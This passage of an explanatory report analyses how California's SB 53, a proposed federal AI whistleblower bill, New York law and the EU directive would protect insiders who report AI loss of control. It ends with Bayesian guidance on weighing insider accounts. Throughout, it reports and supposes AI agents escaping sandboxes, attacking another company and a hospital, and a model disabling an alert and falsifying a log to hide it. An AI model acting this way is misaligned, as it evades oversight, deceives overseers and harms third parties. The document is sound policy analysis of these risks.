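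| Who | Violation of law | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected if they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Yes | No | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague with power to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes | For a danger: the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
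| Contractor, outside evaluator or board member | No | No | Nobody |

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks the phrase probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court might read it differently. A broad reading could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, since the labour code's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss. A narrow reading could include only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. An engineer who trains models and reads their transcripts might be the first to notice an escape, but not know whether they are a covered employee until a judge decides.

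The law does not protect contractors, which is a serious omission because AI companies use them for some of the testing likely to reveal an escape. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee. The METR and Redwood researchers who spent six days at OpenAI could not make that argument. The law also does not protect whistleblowers' relatives. LawAI considers this a strong deterrent in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Staff whose employment contracts fall under another jurisdiction's law are not protected either. The text does not mention former employees, so it is unclear whether they are covered.

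Journalists, advocacy groups and outside safety researchers are not protected recipients under SB 53, so the law would probably not help the three employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. It would help a covered employee who had signed something like OpenAI's old exit papers, because a developer may not make or enforce any contract that stops a covered employee from taking a protected report to a protected recipient (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025).

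A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. This partly meets the 2024 letter's request for an anonymous route to the board, although the company still runs the process.

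Employees may go to the state first. They can call the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, and the attorney general refers calls to the appropriate authority.

### What an employee has to believe, and what a company has to prove

To be protected, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, but does not have to be right. LawAI regards this standard as favourable to whistleblowers. It also means that legal protection for a report does not show that the report is accurate. The law would protect an employee who mistook a planned test for an escape, provided the mistake was reasonable and the danger would have been catastrophic.

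The anonymous internal process requires only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI found that this difference could leave some employees unprotected. An employee who sincerely reports a danger through the process, but has too little evidence for reasonable cause, may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

In court, the employee must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate and independent reasons. That requirement could decide a dispute like the one over Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI, although SB 53 probably would not cover that dismissal because Beiermeister's known objection was to a product feature, not a catastrophic risk. A judge can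 order temporary relief early in the case and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees into silence. A winning employee may recover attorney's fees.

According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections, a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million. An employee's lawsuit for damages is a stronger deterrent, but the employee has to pursue it, perhaps for years, against a company with far more money.

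### What the company has to report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the deadlines start at discovery, a company that is slow to notice an incident, as OpenAI was with the Hugging Face attack, can go a long time without having to report it.

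SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around their oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had given the example of a company that ignores its own safety policy without breaking any law. For large developers, ignoring a published framework is now a violation, and any employee may report it.

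They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The maximum penalty for breaking these duties is $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation. That is a hundred times the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, and only large frontier developers face it, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents.

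### Three cases

Suppose the engineer who knows about March saw a model reach the internet from its sandbox. Staff noticed within the hour and shut it down, and it did no harm. This is not a critical safety incident, so the company does not have to report it. The engineer can safely go to a government agency only if the escape reveals a violation, such as the company failing to install an isolation measure promised in its published framework. A covered employee could also go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believed the escape revealed a catastrophic danger. Evading a developer's control is on the list of catastrophic behaviours, but the employee would still need grounds for thinking it could lead to deaths or losses on the required scale. Most sandbox escapes would probably not meet that standard. The engineer could still tell their manager, but SB 53 would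 not protect them from dismissal for doing so.

In the second case, a model doing routine work inside the company switches off an alert and writes a false log entry to hide it. This meets SB 53's definition of deception if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The company then has 15 days to report it. During that time, a covered employee can report the danger to the attorney general. Other employees have no violation to report until the deadline passes, unless the company has broken some other duty. Once it passes, any employee can tell a government agency if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company did not report the episode.

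That last belief may be hard to form, since the company's reports are confidential. LawAI sees a useful side effect, which is that a company wanting to avoid mistaken complaints has a reason to tell its staff when it has filed. The company and an employee could also reasonably disagree about whether the risk rose "materially", and so about whether an incident qualified. The employee would be protected even if a court later agreed with the company.

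In the third case, the company hides an incident. An agent escapes, disables a hospital's computers and causes an injury, and the executives decide not to report it. The company is in violation once 15 days have passed since they discovered the incident, and any employee can report it to the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services or another government agency. Employees may also tell a superior, though that may be unwise if the superior was involved. To prove the violation, the state would need evidence that the incident happened and that the company knew about it.

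If the hospital attack had injured nobody and caused only modest losses, the company could usually keep it secret legally. But if it publicly claimed that its sandboxes had held, it might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Any employee could report such a statement to the state with legal protection, which they would not have if the company had stayed silent.

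A contractor who had read the transcripts would have no protection in any of these cases. SB 53 does require the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, and the contractor could use it in the second and third cases. But the office must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. Nothing in SB 53 would stop the company from ending the contract.

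### What the public would see

Very little of this information would reach the public directly. Under SB 53, California's public records act does not apply to companies' incident reports, their assessments of risk from internal use, or reports from covered employees. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

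That leaves two yearly summaries, both beginning on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must summarise the reports from covered employees that the attorney general's office has reviewed. Both summaries go to the Legislature and the governor. They must be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general's summary need not include reports from employees who are not covered, even if they describe the same incident as a covered employee's report.

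A forecaster might therefore learn from a summary that the state reviewed two incidents, but not which companies they happened at or whether either was a loss of control. A summary that lists no incidents would also be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The state has already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, so the first summary could truthfully list none even though OpenAI's agents broke into another company that year.

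Court cases would probably be more informative. An employee who sued over retaliation would normally have to describe the report in public filings, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would make the company's conduct public. Either kind of case could take much longer than a forecasting question allows.

### The law's first year

Nobody appears to have publicly invoked SB 53's whistleblower protections in 2026, though an employee could have reported confidentially without anyone outside the state government knowing. The public accusations came from outside the companies. In February the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, which OpenAI disputed (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). In September the group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so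 (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). The group could make this second allegation without a whistleblower because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

The largest legal action over a loss of control is California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. The suit does not depend on SB 53. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law instead. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to prove a breach of that law too. But the complaint opens with the argument that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the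 public about it. The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and is seeking, among other remedies, $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

Most of the striking facts in the complaint's introduction come from OpenAI and from the victim of the attack. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If those figures are right, investigators using subpoenas learned of about three times as many incidents as the company had volunteered. Little is known about how serious they were, since the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all of them. SB 53 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report any of them.

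The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The employees are warning of a risk rather than reporting an incident, and the state quotes them to argue that the problem is urgent. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, and staff testimony could matter a great deal to that claim at trial. The complaint names no whistleblower, but one may still have come forward, since the state may have confidential sources.

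OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides therefore disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

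### Why the law is narrow, and whether it should be

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. Lawmakers narrowed the second before passing it. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes a version that required annual audits by outside firms to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final law instead requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties. The earlier version also required the attorney general to publish a yearly summary of all incident and whistleblower reports.

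*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. That title may be a little harsh, because employees can now report failures to disclose incidents or follow a safety framework, neither of which was illegal before. But someone who read only the headlines about the law might well assume it protects any worker who raises an alarm about AI.

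In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Wiener told KQED that the law was strong and that he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. By September, he was saying that Newsom should have signed the original bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). These views are compatible, since a weaker law that passes can be better than a stronger one that the governor vetoes.

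A threshold that misses an attack by hundreds of agents on another company looks too high, even though there is a reasonable case for a high one. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas some other states, such as New York, protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The case for a high threshold is that troubling model behaviour is so common that an agency receiving a report on every incident would struggle to find the serious ones. A narrow definition of covered employees should also produce better-informed reports, as LawAI acknowledges, because those employees are likely to understand the risks best.

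LawAI's other main worry is that officials might be unable to act on a report that a covered employee makes under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The state would at least have a dated record of the report.

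OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, thought the changes might be necessary but would burden smaller competitors, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had made much the same point about smaller companies when arguing for lighter state rules.

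OpenAI's proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, because it defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It would not clearly cover a model that escaped its sandbox but moved only within its developer's network.

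## The proposed federal act and other laws

SB 53 does little for an engineer whose employment contract falls under another state's law, and US federal law might not help either. The federal whistleblower laws that cover private companies mostly protect people who report a particular kind of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, but it covers only government employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body.

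Staff of federal contractors are a partial exception. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point to a law from the 2013 defence bill that protects employees of contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. That law and a parallel one for defence contractors both cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the Defense Department awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI in summer 2025, so some of their staff may have more protection than they realise. But a company could argue that a sandbox escape had nothing to do with its government work, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

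Congress may soon strengthen the contractor rules. Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that the Senate took up a bill in May 2026 to protect contractors' staff even when a federal employee orders the retaliation. The House debated it on 30 November but postponed the final vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). The bill isn't about AI and would not help an engineer whose employer retaliated on its own initiative.

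### What the federal bill counts as a danger

Six U.S. senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. The lead sponsor, Grassley, had written to OpenAI about its secrecy agreements the year before. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460. The bill would protect reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations", so a report of a loss of control would be covered only if the event fits one of those terms.

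The U.S. Senate's text defines an AI security vulnerability as "any failure or lapse in security" that could let a person or a foreign entity acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". Technology counts as emerging if it matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. "Other means" could include an accidental leak, but somebody must still be able to acquire the technology. If a model reaches the internet and only reads web pages, nobody has acquired the technology. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server might fit the definition, because a person could then take the copy. A sandbox with a hole that an intruder could use might also fit, even if the model never used it.

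An AI violation can be "any violation of Federal law" connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. That would probably cover a company that defrauded its investors by hiding a model's escape, but the escape itself probably breaks no federal law. The term also includes "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Most reports of a loss of control would have to rely on this second part of the definition.

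Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about government employees. In a 2008 ruling on the dismissal of Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. A model able to shut down one hospital's computers might therefore qualify under the federal bill, even if the danger fell far short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

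AI insiders may find the word "specific" harder to satisfy. Coxon's warning about AI systems pursuing goals their developers never set could describe every model at every lab. An engineer who reported that agents in one test environment could reach outside networks, and that the next run would start on Monday, would have a much better claim. That report would also be better evidence because an investigator could check it.

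The bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, but not reports of the danger alone, a condition that government employees do not face. Gitau and colleagues say this wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and that courts could take years to settle what an "appropriate" response is. Meanwhile, a company could argue that almost any response, however cosmetic, left the employee with nothing to report. Gitau and colleagues also think the employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response.

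That last objection may be a little too strong, because the bill also protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is an AI violation, even if the employee is wrong on either point. But an employee has to know what the response was to form a reasonable belief about it, and the staff closest to a model often don't. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May 2026 could have described the agents' behaviour well without knowing what executives had decided to do about it. Read literally, the bill also might not protect the first person to tell a manager about a danger, since nobody has yet failed to respond. A court might well avoid that result, because the bill expressly protects internal reports, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't be sure that it would.

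Suppose again that a model reached the internet in March and staff shut it down within the hour. The response looks appropriate, so the engineer would probably have no protection for reporting the escape unless the company had left the same hole open afterwards. The engineer would have a stronger claim if a model switched off an alert and wrote a false log entry, and managers did nothing, but would still need to explain what danger the model posed to the public. A company that hid an attack on a hospital would almost certainly meet the definition.

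### Who could report, and to whom

The federal bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, including contractors who grade transcripts. Former employees would gain the most relative to SB 53, which does not mention them, because people are usually freer to talk after they leave. The bill also applies to far more companies than SB 53 because it has no computing or revenue threshold. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person to work. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include hospital software that prioritises patients, but excludes common products such as word processors.

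Staff of outside evaluators would generally still have no legal protection against retaliation by the lab whose model they test. Gitau and colleagues explain that these researchers work for their own organisation, which may have an unpaid partnership with the lab. If the lab ended the partnership because of a report, the researcher would have no claim against the lab. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would include the METR and Redwood researchers who went to OpenAI, assuming they had such an agreement.

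Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a superior, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. The bill would also protect testimony in a federal investigation.

Disclosures to Congress are an important way for information to reach outsiders. Companies' incident reports to California are confidential, but a member of Congress who learned of an escape could hold a hearing, question executives and publish the answers. Members would not have to do this, though, and might keep the information confidential. A company would reasonably worry about letting whistleblowers give sensitive information to any of several hundred members, whose offices are not equally secure.

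The list does not include the public, journalists or outside safety groups, so the bill would probably not have helped the three employees OpenAI fired in October 2026. Coxon's statement on X would not qualify, and Coxon's evidence to the New York City Council might not either, because a city council is not obviously a regulatory or law enforcement agency.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect people who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information. They describe protection for public disclosure as unprecedented in the United States, but government employees already have it to some extent. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on overnight flights. The AI bill takes its danger standard from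 the law that protected MacLean, but unlike that law, it does not let whistleblowers choose whom to tell.

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. An engineer who relied on memory to describe a model's escape would be fairly safe on this point, but one who took a transcript home might face an argument that taking it was illegal. The bill has no rule for resolving that dispute.

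### Complaints, courts and contracts

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure that Congress wrote for aviation whistleblowers. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not delayed it in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53 and favours the employee.

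An employee must complain to the Labor Department before going to court, and the aviation procedure allows only 90 days for that. Gitau and colleagues summarise the limit for going to court as six years after the retaliation or three years after discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, with a cap of ten years. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might therefore lose the chance to sue years before the court deadline.

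An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The value of double back pay at an AI lab depends on whether it includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, double back pay for a year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000. That would be a large sum for most people, but it would be trivial for the company and possibly much less than the engineer had lost in shares.

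Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and a company could not make them arbitrate before seeking relief. The ban on forced arbitration would also help outsiders, because arbitration is usually private, while a lawsuit normally produces public filings and sometimes sworn testimony.

This bill would have made OpenAI's old exit agreements much weaker. Former staff could have reported a danger to Congress whatever they had signed, and cancelling their equity in response would arguably have been retaliation, because the bill also covers conditions after employment. But OpenAI could still have asked people to sign, and the agreements could still have scared them.

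### Progress in Congress

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker updated in June 2026, showed no action after that. In June, sponsors Grassley and Coons proposed adding nearly the same protections to the defence authorisation bill, which senators often try to amend with unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

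The amendment then stalled along with the defence bill. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the watchdog group POGO, but a Senate motion to take up the Senate version failed despite a 50 to 46 vote in favour. That left the committee's text as the Senate's starting point for negotiations with the House. The two chambers were still reconciling their versions on 6 October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Negotiators could add the whistleblower protections to a compromise, but the protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

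Rep. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the House bill, also included whistleblower protections in a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The contents list of this discussion draft, from his office in June 2026, includes a section on "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Sayidali and colleagues think the draft addresses the problem "to an extent" but consider Grassley's bill stronger.

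The draft's other provisions make it contentious. It would require audits of the leading labs twice a year but freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. If the freeze applied to SB 53, employees in California could lose some of their protection, because a company's failure to follow its safety framework might no longer be a violation of state law that they could report.

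Members of Congress have proposed other measures since September. On 9 October three House members from both parties introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The bill also covers former workplaces, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office. Such a law could matter if an AI company falsely told customers that its sandboxes had contained its models. Democrats also put forward a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for harm, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over logs and its staff to testify, so a liability law could bring out evidence even when no whistleblower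 volunteers it.

### Arguments about the bill

Supporters of the bill mostly argue that insiders see danger first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter in which 22 groups wrote that employees, rather than regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about the technologies they build, often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. The signers included the National Whistleblower Center, which supports whistleblowers across industries. Sponsors add that secrecy agreements have a "chilling effect" on reports to the federal government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Sen. Chris Coons's office.

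These arguments support protecting insiders more than believing them. The groups cite disclosures that turned out to be useful, and people remember those better than mistaken ones. Investigators can work out which reports are accurate only if somebody makes them, so this isn't a reason to oppose the bill.

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to close three gaps. They are most concerned that it helps people only after they have spoken. A company could keep using contracts that it cannot enforce against a whistleblower, and staff who don't know their rights would still obey them. They cite the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and found in a March 2026 report that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when unenforceable. They suggest copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which imposing a silencing agreement can itself be a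 violation. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

They also object that the bills cover only people a company pays, leaving out invited testers and unpaid academics, who can lose their access if they find something inconvenient. But they accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off, which makes this gap difficult to close. A court would have to decide whether a lab closed an account because of a report or because the tester broke a rule, and adversarial testers break rules fairly often.

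The remaining gap is that the bill does not mention equity. Its ban on discrimination "in any other manner" might cover taking back vested shares or shutting someone out of a share sale. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that explicitly lists equity clawbacks as retaliation. Gitau and colleagues think that vested equity is probably recoverable under the bill as written, but that courts often regard the value of unvested equity as speculative. That uncertainty would matter most to senior staff, who have the most equity to lose.

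Gitau and colleagues go further. Their proposals include fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, criminal penalties for individuals who retaliate, and protection for reports that a company has broken a state AI law. They also want to protect workers on visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country if they lost their job. An engineer in that position might not report a model's escape, even if the back pay were generous.

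The two critiques share three authors, and both come from people who work on strengthening whistleblower protection, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be. No major AI company appears to have publicly opposed the bill. The companies may have little reason to oppose it while it is stalled, and may find it awkward to argue against protecting whistleblowers.

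An employer could still make a reasonable case against the bill. It would apply the same vague test of an "appropriate" response to a frontier lab and to a small firm that uses AI to sort job applications. Safety staff also often disagree with their managers about how to handle risks, and the bill could turn some of those disagreements into federal complaints. The requirement of a substantial and specific danger would screen out many of these complaints, but often only after the company had paid lawyers to make the argument.

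### New York and the European Union

New York's existing law is close to the proposed federal standard. Section 740 of the state's labour law, in its current form since 26 January 2022, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike under the federal bill, protection does not depend on whether the employer responded appropriately, so an engineer at a lab's New York office could more easily report a lawful but dangerous test under state law. But New York's law does not mention national security, and a danger confined to the company's own computers might not threaten public health or safety.

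An employee in New York can report to a superior or to a public body, such as a regulator, a court or a legislator. Before going to a public body, they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and a reasonable belief that the employer would destroy evidence. The exception for destruction of evidence suits AI incidents well because the company holds nearly all the logs.

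The European Union protects more people, but mainly when they report a breach of EU law. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers workers, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. The directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. On 24 November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports.

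The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include loss of control, and to report serious incidents. An insider who knew that a company had ignored one of these duties could report it. But the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an unreleased model's escape might not break any EU rule. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe, but European law might do little to stop an American employer from firing them.

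The directive protects some people who go public. They generally qualify if they reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can also go public directly if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably not deal with the problem. This protection is similar to the last request in the 2024 "right to warn" letter.

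| Law | Who is protected | For what danger | Reporting to whom | Is the public a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Covered employees | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague who can investigate | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI, or a violation of federal law | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superior, or colleague who can act | No |
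| New York section 740, current form since January 2022 | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law | Superior or public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | No |
| EU directive, for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Most people with a work connection to the company, including board members | Breach of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the AI Office | Yes, under conditions |

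## When an insider's account should be believed

All four of these laws can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, if the belief was reasonable. That protection makes an engineer more likely to report a model's escape, but whoever hears the report still has to decide whether the escape happened. Judging whether the engineer seems honest isn't enough, because honest people misread what they see, and because people say some things about their employer whether or not anything has gone wrong.

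### Weighing an account with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happened with the chance that it didn't. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If H is the event and E is the evidence, the rule is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

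The left side is the odds that the event happened after hearing the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however dramatic it sounds.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% probability that a particular company lost control of a model last year. An engineer then comes forward with a detailed account, including the date, the system and what the model did. The forecaster thinks there was a 30% chance of hearing such an account if the event happened, since witnesses might be too scared to speak, and a 1% chance if it didn't. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

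| What the forecaster hears | Chance if it happened | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed account | 30% | 1% | 30 | 61% |
| A general alarm about the company | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Silence (no detailed account) | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 3.6% |

If 5% of 1,000 such companies lost control of a model, the 50 that did would produce 15 true accounts, and the 950 that did not would produce about 9.5 false ones. So 15 of about 24.5 accounts, or 61%, would be true.

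A general alarm, such as a former employee calling the company reckless, barely changes the forecaster's estimate because worried people leave AI companies in both good and bad years. Silence also changes it little, because the forecaster would have put the chance of silence at 70% even if there had been an incident.

The result depends heavily on the 1% chance of a false account. If false accounts were three times as common, the same account would raise the probability to only 34%. If they were ten times rarer, it would raise it to 94%. Doubling the 30% to 60% would have a smaller effect, giving 76%. So a forecaster should focus mostly on how a false account could arise. The 1% covers everyone at the company who might come forward during the year, and it includes honest mistakes as well as lies.

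The starting probability matters too. If it is 1%, the detailed account raises it to only 23%. If blocked escape attempts counted as loss of control, the starting probability would be close to 100%, because companies routinely report such attempts, and even an excellent witness's testimony would barely raise it.

If a colleague of the engineer also speaks up, but knows only what the engineer said over lunch, the colleague would repeat the story about as readily whether it was true or false. The ratio for this statement is therefore close to 1, and the probability stays near 61%. A colleague who knows the engineer's work well enough to catch an obvious invention might repeat a true story 80% of the time and a false one 75% of the time, which would raise the probability to 63%. A forecaster who mistook the colleague for an independent witness and applied the ratio of 30 again would arrive at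 98%.

### What makes an account stronger

First-hand access mainly reduces the chance of an honest mistake. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that Microsoft had released GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a joint safety board (Hendrix, 2024, in *Transcript*). She was careful to present this as something the press had already reported. Her position makes it more likely that the reports were right, but listeners could not count her as a separate source on the release itself.

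Specific details make an insider's account more believable mainly when an investigator can check them. *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (Bell and Loftus, 1989) found that mock jurors gave more weight to testimony with minor details, even when the details had little to do with the crime. Anyone inventing a story can add such details. *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) found that truthful people gave more details that an investigator could check. A server name and a date are therefore better evidence than a vivid description of the mood in the room. An engineer who gives them also risks being contradicted, since the company could show that the server was switched off that day.

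Toner told the senators she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. Insiders may be vague because a contract limits what they can say, so vagueness doesn't show that a witness knows little. But a forecaster still has to work from what the witness said, without guessing at the missing details.

A witness's manner is a poor guide to whether they are telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

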